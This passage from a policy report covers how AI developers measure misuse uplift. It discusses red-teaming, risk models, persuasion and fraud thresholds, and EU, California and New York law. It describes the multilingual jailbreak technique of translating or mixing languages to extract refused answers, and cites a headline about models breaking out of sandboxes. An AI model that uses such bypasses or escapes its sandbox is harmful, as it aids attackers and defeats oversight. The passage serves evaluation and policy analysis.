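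There is a case for treating them differently, because precaution has a downside. The first filters on Fable 5 blocked a lot of harmless biology. Anthropic cut blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Blocks fell by about another 40% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 (Help Net Security, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). A developer that always assumed the worst would withhold a lot of useful help from researchers. But a developer could still state in advance how much doubt is enough to treat a threshold as crossed.

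### Expert opinion and risk models

Most of the evidence in these decisions is some form of expert judgement. Experts are good at finding particular weaknesses that wouldn't be visible in a success rate, such as the model's tendency to carry out flawed plans. They are less reliable at estimating uplift. Paskov and colleagues point out that *red-teaming*, in which testers try to get harmful help from a model, often lacks the controlled comparison needed to estimate the model's effect.

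People can also misjudge how much a model helped them, as the software developers in METR's first trial did. So when 13 of 16 participants say a task would have been impossible without the model, this is evidence that they found it very useful, but not that they would have failed without it.

Surveys of experts have a similar weakness. For example, forecasters overestimated the models in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Expert surveys can still be useful, but this error is a reason to check them against trials where possible.

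A *risk model* combines such estimates. In its simplest form, it multiplies the number of people who attempt something harmful (N), their chance of success (p) and the harm from each success (H). The effect of AI is the difference between the totals with and without it:

extra expected harm = N₁ × p₁ × H₁ − N₀ × p₀ × H₀

A small uplift for many people can then matter as much as a large one for a few:

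| Invented numbers | People or teams who try | Success without AI | Success with AI | Extra successes | Loss per success | Extra expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many amateurs | 10,000 | 1% | 1.2% | 20 | $5 million | $100 million |
| A few skilled teams | 5 | 10% | 50% | 2 | $50 million | $100 million |

Both rows have the same extra loss, although AI multiplies success by only 1.2 in the first and by 5 in the second. A trial could easily detect the second effect but would almost certainly miss the first.

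The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If AI also persuades a tenth more amateurs to try, 11,000 people will have 132 successes instead of 100, and the extra loss rises to $160 million. If each success by a skilled team costs $50 billion instead of $50 million, as it might with a weapon that starts a pandemic, the teams' extra loss rises to $100 billion, and the amateurs' extra loss is negligible by comparison. The possibility of such large losses is the main argument for focusing thresholds on weapons.

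Uplift trials measure only the change in p. Developers have to estimate the number of attackers and the harm from other evidence, and there is very little of it for catastrophic attacks. If each of the three factors could be three times too high or too low, the product could be off by a factor of 27 in either direction. Risk models are therefore better for finding which assumption matters most than for producing a single figure. Anthropic seems to rely on them less in biology than elsewhere. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an essay on the company's August 2026 risk report, describes its treatment of chemical and biological weapons as less formalized than its treatment of AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

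### Language help, persuasion and fraud

None of the three developers has a threshold for fluency or translation. The most closely related capability is persuasion, which each developer handles differently. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. OpenAI included persuasion in its first framework in 2023, but removed it in April 2025 and now deals with it through rules on how people may use its products. Anthropic's policy has thresholds for weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but none for persuasion or fraud.

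Anthropic does test how well its models can plan and run a simulated influence campaign, but no result would trigger a commitment to stronger safeguards under its scaling policy. In these tests, a version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training did better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report also includes influence operations, scams and fraud among its seven areas of harm.

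One argument for setting no threshold for persuasion and fraud is that thresholds exist to prevent catastrophes. A fraud victim may lose her savings, but banks and police can respond to the first cases before there are millions more. A threshold for language help would also come too late, because many models already write fluent English, including some that anyone can download. And a developer can't withhold good translation from scammers without also withholding it from the second-language writers who benefit most. Monitoring accounts and banning those that commit fraud does much less harm to everyone else.

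One argument for including them, based on the first row of the table above, is that many small harms can add up to as much as one large one, and an approach that looks only for catastrophes will not count them. Thresholds also give developers a reason to measure. Anthropic has run trials on weapons partly because its policy requires a judgement about them, while the public evidence on fraud consists mostly of misuse reports without a baseline. Persuasion also may not be a fixed ability that every model already has. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models changed opinions more than elite debaters did, and later models may do better still.

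The arguments against a threshold are convincing for translation and fluency, where one couldn't lead to any useful decision, but less convincing for persuasion. For fraud, a duty to measure and publish uplift would probably be more useful than a threshold, because the results could help banks and police even without stopping a release.

Language also affects the thresholds for weapons, although none of the definitions mentions it. If a novice who speaks only Telugu gets more help from a model than one who speaks English, a developer that tests only in English will underestimate the uplift. Safeguards can also be weaker in other languages. Frontier Model Forum says people can translate a prohibited request into a language in which the model has had little safety training, or mix several languages in one request, to get an answer the model would refuse to give in English. It recommends testing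 the model and the finished product separately, because the failure could be in the model's training or in the filters around it.

No developer can test 7,000 languages thoroughly. The Frontier Model Forum suggests full testing for a few priority languages, basic testing for more and a minimum level of safety for the rest. It recommends testing attempts to get around safeguards in more languages than ordinary use, because an attacker can choose whichever language works best. An attacker who doesn't speak that language could have another model translate the request and the answer, so ordinary language help can weaken safeguards against much more serious kinds of help.

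### What the law requires

According to Paskov and colleagues, the EU AI Act requires evaluations of frontier models, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report publicly on their safety evaluations. None of the three laws sets an amount of uplift above which a developer may not release a model.

The EU law has the strictest testing requirements. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including *adversarial testing* (deliberate attempts to make the model do harm). A voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show compliance lists human uplift studies as one possible method. The code also includes harmful manipulation among the four risks developers must assess, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so European rules cover persuasion even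 where a developer's own thresholds don't.

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and to publish summaries of their assessments when they release a model. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, so thousands of separate frauds would not normally count, whatever their total cost.

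The Californian law also sets a baseline, under which a risk doesn't count as catastrophic if it comes from information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. A developer can therefore point to a textbook or a website, but not to a competitor's model. The rule works well for facts, but how it applies to language help is less clear. A model that explains a public protocol in plain words adds no new information, yet it may be the reason a novice can follow the protocol.

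New York's law takes effect in January 2027. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out, all three laws build on developers' voluntary frameworks. This has made some of the voluntary promises enforceable without making them more precise. A Californian official can check whether a developer published its framework and carried out the assessments it described. But if the framework sets the limit at "significant" help, the official has no figure to check the developer's judgement against.
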